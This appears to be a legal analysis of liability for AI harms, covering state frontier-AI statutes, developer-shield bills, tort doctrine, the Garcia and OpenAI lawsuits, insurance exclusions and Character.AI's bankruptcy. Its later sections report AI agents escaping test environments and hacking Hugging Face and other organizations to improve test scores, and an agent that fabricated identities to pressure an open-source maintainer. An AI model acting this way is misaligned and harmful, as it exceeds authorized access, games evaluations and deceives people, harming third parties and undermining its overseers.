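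The requirement to follow the framework places some limits on labs. If a lab promises to withhold any model that gives expert-level help with biological weapons and then releases one anyway, it has broken the law. But each lab writes its own framework, and the laws specify the topics it must address but not how much risk is too much, so a lab can reduce its obligations by promising less. The Illinois audit doesn't change this, because the auditor checks whether the developer has complied with the act's requirements, including its own framework, and doesn't certify that the model is safe.

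The penalties are also small. A $1m penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500m a year, and at most a thousandth of the property damage that the laws count as catastrophic. But a lab could face several penalties if it commits several violations, and bad publicity might cost it more than any one penalty.

Smaller frontier developers face even less pressure. All three laws require them to report critical safety incidents, but each law's main penalty clause applies only to large developers. A lab with $400m in revenue that hid an incident would break the law without risking that penalty.

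The reporting rules also leave out many near misses. SB 1047 would have required developers to report events such as the theft of a model's weights if they demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. Under the three enacted laws, a theft or a loss of control counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Neither is required when a model deceives its developer to get around monitoring in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into another company's computers without hurting anyone would often not count. If Weil is right that near misses are the best opportunity to make developers pay for catastrophic risk, states should want more of them reported.

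For compensation, victims have to rely on other law. In nearly identical words, all three statutes preserve people's existing rights and remedies. New York and Illinois expressly create no new right for individuals to sue over violations, and only California's attorney general can seek the penalties in SB 53. (California does let employees sue over retaliation.)

New York's law also states that nothing in it prevents a large developer from arguing that another person or factor was responsible for the harm. This clause confirms that the legislature didn't intend to make developers automatically liable for harm their models contribute to, though it creates no new defense.

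Although these laws aim at the developer, they do little to decide who pays after a catastrophe. They may help victims indirectly, because a published framework is evidence of what a lab knew and promised. That evidence will be limited because labs can redact their frameworks for reasons such as trade secrets and security, and incident reports are exempt from public records laws.

### Bills that would protect developers

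Some bills would reduce developers' liability under ordinary law, and California's SB 813 began as one of them. Its March 2025 version would have had private organizations approved by the attorney general certify AI models and applications. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025), certification would have been a complete defense to claims for personal injury or property damage, except for intentional misconduct. As the committee summarized it, the defense depended on whether the product was certified, not on who was sued, so a deployer could probably have used it too.

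The committee objected that immunity discourages care and makes injured people bear losses they didn't cause. The bill let the attorney general revoke a certifier's approval if a product it had certified caused significant harm, but a victim injured while the product was certified would have had no claim.

The law that Newsom signed on September 9, 2026, does not include the defense. By that summer, the bill had become a plan for a state commission to write auditing standards, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026). The legislature then dropped the commission as well. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until January 1, 2028, to set criteria for designating expert auditors, but does not require any company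 to hire one.

If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit met a standard identified under the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." A developer accused of negligence could therefore use an audit as evidence of care, and so could a deployer, because the clause covers the use of AI as well as its development. The clause is much weaker than the original defense. It gives companies some reason to get audited, but the victim could still win.

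Illinois SB 3444, introduced in February 2026 as the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), is a much stronger shield. (It is a separate bill from the Illinois law in the table.) As introduced, it would free a frontier developer from liability for "critical harms" if the developer:

- didn't cause them intentionally or recklessly;
- published a safety protocol and followed it before releasing the model;
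- published a transparency report when it released the model.

Victims couldn't recover from such a developer for negligence alone. A developer could also skip the publications for a new model if it didn't reasonably foresee that the model's capabilities or risks would differ materially from those of a model it had already evaluated.

The bill defines a critical harm as one that kills or seriously injures at least 100 people or causes at least $1bn in property damage. A lab whose carelessness seriously injured 99 people could owe all of them damages, but it might owe nothing if it injured 100. Liability would fall to zero once the harm became catastrophic, which is the reverse of what Weil proposes and hard to defend as deterrence.

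A supporter could argue that no company can insure against unlimited losses, and that clear duties are better than the threat of bankruptcy. That supports capping liability or creating a compensation fund, but it doesn't justify leaving victims with nothing. Because the bill protects only developers, victims could still sue a careless deployer, such as a power company, but the deployer would have less money and less control over the model than the developer.

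### Federal preemption

Congress could override these state laws, because a valid federal statute prevails over conflicting state law. SB 53 expressly doesn't apply where federal law preempts it. But in July 2026, Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026) described the three state laws as essentially a national framework that exists "even without federal action." Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market, according to Capitol News Illinois (2026). The sponsor of the Illinois law said at its signing that the state was not willing to wait for Congress.

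The December 2025 executive order that preceded the Justice Department's intervention in xAI's Colorado lawsuit does not change this by itself. The president can tell federal lawyers to challenge state laws, but a court needs legal grounds to strike them down.

The states also allow federal standards to substitute for their own requirements in some cases. California and New York can let developers satisfy their incident-reporting duties by following an equivalent federal standard. Illinois allows compliance with a federal standard to replace compliance with its act more generally, but only if that standard also requires comparable outside audits.

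If Congress acts, the wording of the law will affect whether victims can still sue. A federal law that displaced only state rules on safety frameworks and reporting would remove the duties in the table but leave intact the right to sue for an injury. A law that also displaced state tort claims against AI developers, without creating a federal claim to replace them, would do nationwide roughly what SB 3444 would do in Illinois, and it might not require a developer to publish a safety protocol first.

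## Can a developer be liable in tort for what others do with its model?

A developer can be liable in tort for what others do with its model, but few American courts have ruled on such claims. The state laws on catastrophic AI harm leave compensation to other law, mostly tort law, so victims would have to rely largely on these claims to collect from a lab. RAND's *U.S. Tort Liability for Large-Scale Artificial Intelligence Damages*, a 2024 study by Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey, concludes that developers who neglect safety already face a considerable risk of liability, but that courts in different states could treat misuse by third parties very differently.

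Suppose an attacker uses a lab's model to find a flaw in a power company's software and shuts down a city's grid. Some residents are hurt, several transformers burn out, and factories lose a week of production. The attacker has no money, so the victims sue the lab for negligence.

### Duty and breach

The injured residents never dealt with the lab, but in American law, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm generally owes other people reasonable care. In RAND's view, this duty covers AI developers without any new statute. Courts are more reluctant to find a duty when the immediate danger comes from a criminal. In 2001, New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty, in how they marketed and distributed guns, to people shot with illegally obtained ones. Florida's courts take a broader view, recognizing a duty when an activity creates a foreseeable risk to others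 that the defendant is in a position to control.

A lab that runs its model on its own servers has more control over how its product is used than a gun maker does, because it can block a request or close an account. It loses that control if it publishes the model's weights, but it has control until then.

The victims must then show that the lab was careless, which is hard when the industry has no settled standard of care. Matching competitors' practices isn't a complete defense. In a 1932 case, a court held a tugboat company liable for lacking working radios, even though few tugboat companies supplied them. Falling behind competitors is riskier, and a RAND report warns that labs that don't use industry-leading safety practices may substantially increase their exposure to liability.

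Victims also need to find out what the lab did. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) argues that many labs disclose too little about their testing and safety measures for anyone to verify their claims or establish liability after an accident. The safety frameworks that California requires show what a lab planned to do, but not what it did.

Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), proposes a way around this problem, borrowed from product liability. If a model behaves much as a human wrongdoer would, or clearly fails to meet legitimate expectations of safety, a jury could find the developer careless without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. The law professor Anat Lior similarly argues in Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) that if a self-driving car runs a red light, a court can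 infer fault without examining the underlying data. The proposal is more helpful when an agent hacks someone on its own initiative than when a model answers an attacker's innocent-looking question about a piece of software, because a careful human expert might have answered that question too.

Ramakrishnan also warns that the threat of liability discourages labs from investigating and disclosing new risks, since whatever they find can become evidence against them. Colorado's duty to disclose only *known* limitations creates a similar problem. Ramakrishnan concludes that tort law can't replace regulation that applies before harm occurs, although he thinks negligence is the best basis for tort claims.

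### Causation and the criminal in between

The victims must show that the lab's carelessness made a difference. The test is whether the attack would have failed if the same model had included the missing safeguard, not whether it would have failed without the model. Suppose the attacker had a 5% chance of success without the safeguard and would have had a 4% chance with it. If the attack succeeded, and assuming the safeguard could never have helped the attacker, the chance that its absence made the difference is (5 − 4)/5, or 20%. Civil plaintiffs normally need more than 50%, so the victims would lose, even though the lab raised the risk by a quarter. If the safeguard would have cut the attacker's chance to 2%, the figure would be 60% and the victims could win.

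If the attacker would have switched to another lab's equally unguarded model, the safeguard might have prevented nothing. Every lab could make that argument about the others. Courts don't always apply the usual but-for test of causation strictly in such cases, but it is unclear how far they would depart from it here.

The lab will also argue that the attacker's crime breaks the chain of causation. A deliberate crime often does, but not if the risk of that kind of crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. Two terrorism cases suggest when courts might apply that exception. After the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing, victims sued a manufacturer of ammonium nitrate, arguing that it could have made its product harder to detonate. A federal appeals court ruled against them in 1998, partly because the bombers' crime broke the chain of causation. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, however,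 a federal judge let claims go ahead against the airlines and Boeing, whose cockpit doors the plaintiffs considered too weak.

A cockpit door is supposed to keep intruders out, so a weak one increases the very risk it is meant to prevent, a hijacking. A model's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks seem more like the door than the fertilizer. Labs test for this kind of misuse and publish the results, so they would have difficulty arguing that it was unforeseeable. But if the attacker used the model only to translate emails between accomplices, the fertilizer case is the better comparison.

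Foreseeability is harder to judge when an AI agent acts without specific instructions. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user never asked for that, and the developer may not have anticipated it. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts examine the system's goals, its ability to predict consequences and its safety design, and use a causal graph to trace the harm back to choices by developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. This could organize the evidence well, but a jury would still have to decide what percentage of fault to assign to each party.

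### Lost income, and whether a model is a product

The injured residents and the owner of the transformers can recover damages if they get past these obstacles. The factories mostly can't, because negligence law generally doesn't compensate purely financial losses. In 2019, the California Supreme Court applied this rule to businesses that lost income because of a huge gas leak near Los Angeles. In a long blackout, lost production could be much of the total cost.

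The rule would protect a careless deployer as well as a careless lab. Ramakrishnan would extend the duty of care to financial and emotional harm when a model behaves much like a person committing a serious wrong. This duty would presumably cover an agent that tricks a pensioner out of her savings, but it wouldn't help the factories much if their only complaint was that the lab had omitted a safeguard.

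Under strict product liability, victims would not have to prove carelessness, but the doctrine applies only if a model counts as a product. Courts traditionally defined a product as a tangible object, and they disagree about whether apps qualify. Even if a model is a product, Ramakrishnan argues, product liability does not easily cover some of the most important risks, including those from storing weights, releasing them openly and using a model inside the lab. If a thief copies a model from a lab's servers, for example, the lab hasn't sold anything. Negligence can apply to all of these activities.

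Ramakrishnan's other main reason for preferring negligence is that society can gain much more from a model than its developer earns. Suppose a model is worth $10bn to the public, earns the lab $2bn and causes $3bn of harm despite every reasonable precaution. Under strict liability, the lab would lose $1bn by releasing it, so it would withhold a model that leaves society $7bn better off. Under negligence, a careful lab doesn't pay for the remaining harm, so it might release a model that does more harm than good. Strict liability for frontier models, which Gabriel Weil proposes, makes more sense if labs would release harmful models more often than they would withhold beneficial ones.

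### Two older rules about suppliers

Courts have dealt with chains of suppliers for a long time, and two of their rules could matter for AI.

Under the *component-part* rule, a company that supplies a part for someone else's product is liable if the part itself was defective and the defect caused the harm. It is also liable if it substantially participated in integrating the part into the product, and the integration created a defect that caused the harm. Otherwise, the maker of a sound, ordinary valve doesn't have to check every machine that contains one.

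Under the *sophisticated intermediary* rule, a supplier may be excused from warning end users if it sells through a knowledgeable buyer. In a 2016 asbestos case, the California Supreme Court required the supplier to prove that it had adequately warned the buyer or that the buyer knew or should have known about the danger. The supplier also had to prove that it had actually and reasonably relied on the buyer to warn others.

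Suppose a software vendor builds an app that uses a lab's model to calculate drug doses. The app connects to the model through an *API*, which lets it send requests to the lab's servers. The model makes an arithmetic error, a nurse relies on the result, and a patient is injured.

| Question | Dosing app that uses an API | Weights that a stranger downloads and modifies |
|---|---|---|
| Was the model itself defective? | Arguable, since a general-purpose model may not have to be reliable at every task | Arguable if safeguards are easy to remove, but the lab will blame the modification |
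| Did the lab help with the integration? | Probably not if it only sold standard access; quite possibly if it fine-tuned the model for dosing | Almost certainly not |
| Could the lab rely on someone else to give warnings? | Perhaps, if the vendor was an expert that knew about the errors | Hardly, since it doesn't know who the stranger is |

In the dosing app example, the lab is in the strongest position if the vendor's experienced engineers read a clear warning about arithmetic errors and ignored it. Its position is much weaker if the vendor is a three-person start-up that signed up in a minute, or if the lab didn't disclose the test results. Even a good warning usually won't excuse a defective design, so the lab could still be liable if it could have cheaply fixed the arithmetic.

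The component-part rule also gives labs a questionable incentive to stay out of vendors' safety work. A lab that helps a vendor build a safer product may become liable for the result, and it has a better defense if it sells access without asking how the model will be used. Colorado's act has the same weakness because it spares model makers that lack "actual knowledge" of how a vendor uses their component.

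Neither rule fits modified weights well. Someone who strips out a model's safeguards to attack a power grid is not an intermediary who will pass on warnings. The victims would do better to argue that the lab was negligent in publishing the weights, because it could foresee that people would remove the safeguards. If another company hosts the modified model for paying customers, that company may be a better defendant than the lab, since it can still shut the model down.

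### *Garcia v. Character Technologies*

The most important ruling so far on an upstream developer is *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of heavy use of the chatbot app Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, which makes the app, as well as its two founders and Google. In May 2025, a judge in the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage, the judge had to assume that her allegations were true.

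The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks and its characters' humanlike mannerisms, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. This distinction will be hard to apply to language models, because what a chatbot writes depends on its training, which is also a design choice by the developer. She also held that releasing the app created a foreseeable risk that the defendants could control, so they owed a duty of care. She was not prepared, at that stage, to treat the chatbot's output as speech protected by the First Amendment.

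Google argued that it neither made nor distributed the app. Garcia alleged that Google had invented and first built the underlying model, contributed AI technology and intellectual property, and supplied the computing power without which the app "wouldn't be a product." The judge accepted this as a claim against a component maker. She added that it would not have been enough to allege that Character Technologies used technology similar to what Google had published.

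The judge also let Garcia pursue her claim that Google had aided and abetted Character Technologies, which requires actual knowledge of the wrongdoing and substantial assistance. Garcia pointed to internal Google reports about the dangers of the earlier model that she said the app was based on. The judge contrasted Google's tailored computing services with the social media platforms in a 2023 Supreme Court case, where terrorists had used the platforms in the same way as everyone else.

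A Google spokesperson said that Google and Character.AI were "entirely separate" and that Google had not created any component of the app, according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*. But their relationship was unusually close. Character.AI's founders had worked on the earlier model at Google, and Google rehired them in 2024 as part of a $2.7bn licensing deal. A lab that sells API access on standard terms looks more like the social media platforms. The ruling is also debatable. The judge cited an earlier case in which designing car seats with the carmaker did not count as substantial participation, and supplying computing power seems, if anything, further from designing the product.

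Google and Character Technologies agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and other families. The ruling therefore shows that a claim against an upstream supplier can survive a motion to dismiss, but not that such a claim can win at trial.

### The suits against OpenAI

More cases are pending against OpenAI. The National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) reports that in February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve private suits alleging that ChatGPT reinforced delusions, endorsed suicidal thoughts and gave information about self-harm. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) makes fairly typical claims, including strict product liability and negligence, each for both defective design and failure to warn.

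State attorneys general have sued too. In June 2026, the Florida Attorney General sued OpenAI under the state's deceptive and unfair trade practices law and under common law. Among other things, Florida wants to stop OpenAI from representing ChatGPT as safe and from collecting minors' data without parental consent, according to EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

OpenAI both built the model and ran the chatbot, so these cases have no separate deployer. The amended complaint in one private suit, published by Tech Justice Law (2025), divides roles only among OpenAI companies. It alleges that one developed and sold the product and managed the subscription service, while another owned the model.

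The suits can still matter for other developers, because courts may decide whether a chatbot is a product, what safeguards a careful developer would have used, and when a user's own actions break the chain of causation. But a ruling against OpenAI wouldn't show how a jury should divide fault between a lab and an independent company that put the lab's model into its own chatbot. It might not even show that the lab would be liable. OpenAI handles its users' conversations and can intervene in them, whereas the independent company would design the app, know more about its users than the lab does, and perhaps set their age limits.

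### California's AB 316

Since January 2026, California's *AB 316* has barred defendants from arguing that an AI system "autonomously caused the harm." The law applies to anyone who developed, modified or used the AI, so it covers both developers and deployers.

The law doesn't make anyone strictly liable. Under the text in FindLaw's *California Code, Civil Code*, a defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability and present evidence that another person or company was at fault. The plaintiff must prove every element of the claim.

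Suppose a hotel lets an agent built on a lab's model run its boilers, the agent turns off an alarm, and a guest is injured as a result. AB 316 prevents both companies from defending themselves by arguing that the agent acted alone, but it doesn't help a jury divide responsibility between them. The lab can argue that the hotel should never have given the agent access to the alarm, and the hotel can argue that the lab knew its model disabled alarms and didn't disclose it.

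The banned argument may be hard to distinguish from a permitted one. A developer cannot argue that "the agent did it, not us", but it can apparently still argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do. A developer whose agent does something strange will presumably rely on the second argument. That argument gets weaker with each similar incident, as legal experts point out in the Independent Tribune's *When AI goes rogue*.

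### When agents break into other organizations' systems

In July 2026, during an OpenAI test of its models' hacking ability, AI agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to a complaint summarized in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026), about 700 agents took part, looking for data that would improve their test scores, and OpenAI had run the test without its usual safeguards against high-risk hacking. OpenAI learned of the attack days later from Hugging Face.

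Other developers soon reported their own incidents. Anthropic disclosed that its models had gained unauthorized access to three organizations' systems during security tests, according to *AI Gone Rogue* (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026). A Meta model hacked another company during testing, according to *Meta AI Agent Hacked Company During Security Test* (Ticong, 2026).

In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI is the obvious defendant because it built the models, designed the test and ran the agents. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but many of its losses, such as the cost of investigating the breach, may count as purely financial, and negligence law often doesn't cover such losses. Laws against hacking are an alternative, but they generally require proof of knowledge or intent, which is hard to provide when no employee told the agents to attack anyone.

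Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, is testing this in a suit it filed against OpenAI on September 29. California's computer crime law covers anyone who "knowingly" accesses a computer without permission or causes someone else's computer to be accessed. According to *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack* (Lotz, 2026), LASST alleges that OpenAI's employees or officers caused the access with actual knowledge or willful blindness. LASST also invokes AB 316, but that law only removes a defense and can't substitute for proof of knowledge. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit." LASST wants a court order rather than damages, and Hugging Face isn't a party, so the suit wouldn't compensate anyone even if it fully succeeded.

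California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the Hugging Face hack "entirely foreseeable," alleging that OpenAI tested models it knew were dangerous, in a flawed environment and without proper oversight. If a court agrees, the finding could help later plaintiffs who sue for negligence. OpenAI replied that it is working on the problem and that the case targets something "every major AI lab" faces, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). That reply suggests that labs now know about the risk, though it may also be a fair objection to being singled out.

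*This team accidentally let AIs loose to attack companies* (Centers, 2026) reports that Irregular, a contractor that builds fake networks for testing AI models, left some of those networks connected to the real internet during tests for several developers. An organization harmed in such a test could sue both the developer and the contractor. The developer would blame the faulty network, and the contractor would respond that the developer should have supervised its own model.

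*AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) describes an incident during a test of a frontier model by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented fake online identities to pressure its maintainer. Nobody had told it to deceive real people. If the code had caused damage, the institute would have been the natural defendant because it ran the test, though suing a government body raises questions of immunity. A claim against the model's developer would have been harder. The developer could have argued that the institute chose the task and how to contain the agent, and knew as much as anyone about the danger. The victim could have replied that the deception came from the model and that the developer should have trained it not to deceive people.

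## Does the party the law names end up paying?

The company the law holds responsible may pay less than its share, or nothing. Jurors may assign some of the blame to the victim or the user, and a contract may require the other company to pay. An insurer may refuse the claim, or the company may go bankrupt before the victim collects.

### Where jurors put the AI's share

In the mock-jury experiment by Nguyen and colleagues, about 36% of the 199 participants blamed the AI system itself, which can't pay. Each participant judged two of four accidents: a fake kidnapping call made with a cloned voice, a weight-loss plan that harmed a man with kidney problems, a leaked manuscript, and an AI system that deleted business data.

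In the first phase, participants assigned percentages of fault to the victim, the AI system, its deployer and its user. In the second, they had to divide the fault again without assigning any to the AI. In the third, they learned how the percentages would determine who paid, and could revise them once more.

Three participants gave the same first answer about the manuscript: victim 10%, deployer 40%, user 35%, AI 15%. Their second answers differed. The table adds what the victim would collect for a $100,000 loss if the user had no money. (The dollar amounts are only for illustration.)

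| Second answer (victim, deployer, user) | Did blame shift, by the broader measure? | By the stricter measure? | Victim collects, several liability | Victim collects, joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10%, 55%, 35% | No | No | $55,000 | $90,000 |
| 12%, 47%, 41% | Yes | No | $47,000 | $88,000 |
| 25%, 30%, 45% | Yes | Yes | $30,000 | $75,000 |

The broader measure assumes that the deployer should take over all of the AI's 15 points, as the first participant decided. It counts any increase in the victim's or the user's blame as a shift. Of the 97 answers that had blamed the AI, 71 (73%) showed a shift.

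The stricter measure assumes that the AI's points should be spread in proportion to the other shares, which gives roughly 12%, 47% and 41%. The second participant did exactly this, so only the third participant's answer counts as a shift. By this measure, blame shifted in 26 of 95 answers, or 27%. (It can't be calculated for two answers that had put all the blame on the AI.)

The 73% figure depends on the view that a deployer should be liable for its AI as an employer is for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues discuss arguments for that view but don't commit to it. The stricter measure is closer to how American law usually reassigns a share that one party can't pay, so 27% is the safer figure to cite. But the second participant's answer still leaves the victim with less money than the first participant's.

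The third phase tested whether jurors change their findings to get the payment they want. Some rules have a sharp threshold, such as joint and several liability that applies only to a party with at least 51% of the fault. Participants who learned of such a rule moved their answer across the threshold in 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 in the control group. Nine of the ten moves helped the victim. One participant raised the deployer's share from 10% to exactly 51%, reasoning that the company might have promised to keep the manuscript safe, although the description mentioned no such promise.

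Nguyen and colleagues conclude that lawmakers could introduce joint and several liability for parties that carelessly deploy or use generative AI and together cause an indivisible harm. Nevada and Oregon, which mostly use several liability in negligence cases, already make a similar exception for some kinds of pollution. In the table, the change would raise the third victim's recovery from $30,000 to $75,000, but it wouldn't restore the $15,000 lost because the juror moved blame to the victim. In 23 of the 97 answers, blame shifted only to the victim, so joint and several liability wouldn't help.

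The evidence that jurors wouldn't abuse the new rule is encouraging but limited. The estimated effect of joint and several liability on its own ranges from 6.4 percentage points against the victim to 7.5 in the victim's favor. Participants also decided alone and didn't know who could pay, whereas a real juror can usually guess that an AI company has more money than the person who typed the prompt.

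A bigger limitation is that the experiment treats developer and deployer as one party and leaves the split to their contract, so it can't show how a jury would divide fault between a lab and a hospital that used its model. At least three participants wrote "developer" when explaining the deployer's conduct, so jurors may need help telling the two apart.

### How contracts move the bill

A contract between a vendor and an employer affects what the companies can recover from each other after a rejected applicant's claim. It doesn't limit what the applicant can claim, because the applicant never agreed to it.

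Many business software contracts cap the vendor's liability at the fees that the customer paid over the previous 12 months. Suppose an applicant wins $200,000, with 60% of the fault on the vendor and 40% on the employer, in a state that allows joint and several liability and doesn't restrict these contracts. The applicant collects everything from the employer, which pays the vendor $30,000 a year for the tool. (The figures are invented.)

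| Contract term | Vendor's final cost | Employer's final cost |
|---|---|---|
| None on liability | $120,000 | $80,000 |
| Vendor's liability capped at one year's fees | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| Employer indemnifies vendor | $0 | $200,000 |
| Vendor indemnifies employer, without a cap | $200,000 | $0 |

The cap has this effect only if it covers the employer's claim for contribution, as a broadly worded cap might. Colorado's ban on indemnities would probably void the third arrangement, but a vendor could argue that a cap isn't an indemnity. If a court agreed, the vendor could keep much of the protection the ban was meant to remove.

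Caps can matter even more between the vendor and the lab that made the model. Suppose the model caused the bias, and the vendor owes $120,000 in each of 50 similar cases, or $6m in total. If the vendor pays the lab $100,000 a year and the lab's liability has the same kind of cap, the vendor recovers less than 2% of its loss. More employers and applicants bring more claims, but the cap doesn't rise unless the vendor's fees to the lab do.

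Developers sometimes accept liability by contract. In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI each promised to protect certain business customers from copyright claims over what their AI tools produced. It makes sense for the developer to bear this risk because it chooses the training data and a customer can't check it. The same reasoning would apply to a bias that comes from the model, but those promises didn't cover discrimination or physical injury.

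A contract can also prohibit certain uses of a model. An employer that lets a model reject applicants without the human review that OpenAI's policies require has broken its agreement. It may then lose an indemnity that depends on following the rules, and the developer may have a claim against it. This gives the employer a reason to review applications properly. But an employer that bought the tool to avoid reading 5,000 applications may well skip the review, and the developer can then blame the employer for a flaw in the model.

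Negotiated contracts are mostly confidential, so it is hard to know how often developers agree to pay for more than copyright claims.

### Whether an insurer will pay

Liability insurance can pay a victim even if the company at fault has little money. For years, most business policies didn't mention AI, so insurers covered losses from it by default. *Arising Out of AI?* (Lyons, 2026) calls this "silent AI" and compares it with how older policies covered hacking losses until insurers excluded them.

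In January 2026, the Insurance Services Office (ISO), which drafts the standard forms used in most American general liability policies, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI. One of them removes coverage for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury "arising out of" generative AI. According to Lyons, the form defines generative AI broadly, as a system trained on data that can create content or responses.

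Suppose a small contractor uses a chatbot to calculate how much weight a deck can hold. The chatbot gets it wrong, the deck collapses, and a guest suffers a $1m injury. An ordinary insurance policy might pay the whole amount. If the policy has an AI exclusion, the insurer can refuse to pay, and if the contractor has only $150,000, that is all the guest collects from him. The contractor is still liable for the full $1m, but the guest is left with the other $850,000 in losses. If the chatbot's developer was also at fault and the state has joint and several liability, the developer could owe the rest.

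Insurers have good reason to worry, because one AI mistake can lead to thousands of similar claims. Lyons gives the example of a miscalibrated AI vision system that passes an entire run of defective products. But it's unclear whether the exclusion would cover this example. A system that only sorts parts into good and bad doesn't obviously create content, though an insurer could argue that each result is a "response."

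The phrase "arising out of" will cause disputes too. Courts often read the phrase as requiring only a loose connection, but they also tend to read exclusions narrowly. An insurer would have a strong case for denying coverage if the chatbot calculated the deck's strength, and a weak one if it only wrote the email scheduling the work.

It is unclear how common these exclusions are. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, a small number in a country with millions of businesses. *Why your clients probably aren't covered for AI* (Lucas, 2026) reports that by November, exclusions were spreading through both general liability policies and the professional policies that cover mistakes in a company's services. Most insurers' policies still do not mention AI, according to a think-tank report described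 in *Think-tank warns brokers against assuming AI is covered* (Rosanes, 2026), but that omission can also lead to disputes over claims.

John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that a broad exclusion could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*). Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, so it has an interest in keeping AI insurable, but the deck example suggests Doyle is right about the confusion.

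The ISO exclusion probably matters less for hiring discrimination, because general liability policies usually don't cover such claims, which fall under separate employment practices insurance. An exclusion in a vendor's professional liability policy could matter more, since a vendor in Workday's position might claim on that policy if its customers or their applicants sued.

A business that loses its ordinary coverage may have trouble replacing it. Rosanes found no replacement from an insurer licensed in the state (an "admitted" product). Specialist coverage does exist. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI products since 2018, and in 2025 Armilla began offering policies through the Lloyd's market for businesses whose AI tools fail.

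In principle, insurance should be easier for a deployer to buy than for a developer. An insurer can examine how one hospital uses one tool and set a price. But a flaw in a general-purpose model could lead to claims from thousands of businesses at once, and the developer's insurer would face all of them. The developer may therefore be the hardest to insure, even though it is best placed to fix the flaw.

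### What Character.AI's bankruptcy leaves for claimants

Character Technologies, which makes the chatbot app Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. It cited high costs "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement," according to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026). The costs may have been the larger problem. Bot Mutiny cites reporting by 404 Media that the company spent $56.1m on computing from January through August and was still losing $8m to $9m a month. Someone injured by its product could therefore go unpaid even if the lawsuits alone would not have bankrupted it.

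Character.AI had more than $50m in debt when it filed for bankruptcy, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*. In December it announced the auction results in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). A company called Smirks and Pangs bid more than $32m for the platform, and Disney bid $20m, mainly for a license to some of Character.AI's intellectual property. Only $24.7m of the Smirks and Pangs bid is cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). The court was due to consider both sales on December 7 and 8.

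The company asked to sell its assets "free and clear" of claims, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). People with claims against it would have to seek payment from the sale money rather than from the buyer. The contract that Smirks and Pangs signed before the auction also required a court finding that it wasn't liable for "any user interactions" before the sale, as Rijo (2026) reported in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*. If the court agrees, a new owner can keep running the app, while liability for what happened before the sale stays with a company that has sold its business.

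*Disney Wants Character.AI's Tech Without Its Lawsuits* (Park, 2026) cites a Wired report that Disney asked Character.AI to file for bankruptcy so that Disney could acquire its technology without the lawsuits. Buyers often have good reasons to use this kind of sale, and it can raise more money for creditors than shutting the company down would. But it also lets a buyer acquire a product without taking on liability for the harm the product caused.

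Filing for bankruptcy automatically pauses most lawsuits against a company. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are generally paid first, and injured people usually share what remains with other unsecured creditors. In a hypothetical case where $30m remains for unsecured creditors who are owed $50m for ordinary debts and $100m for injuries, each would receive 20 cents on the dollar, so a family with a $10m award would get $2m. Liability insurance could add to that amount if the company has a policy that covers the claims. In October, Bot Mutiny found nothing in the filings it reviewed about how the lawsuits would be treated.

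If the company the law names goes bankrupt, claimants could have a much better chance of being paid by a solvent company further up the chain. Bankruptcy pauses lawsuits against the bankrupt company but doesn't normally protect other defendants, and in 2024 the Supreme Court held that a bankruptcy plan can't release claims against them without the claimants' consent. A family that hasn't settled could therefore still sue Google, as Megan Garcia did.

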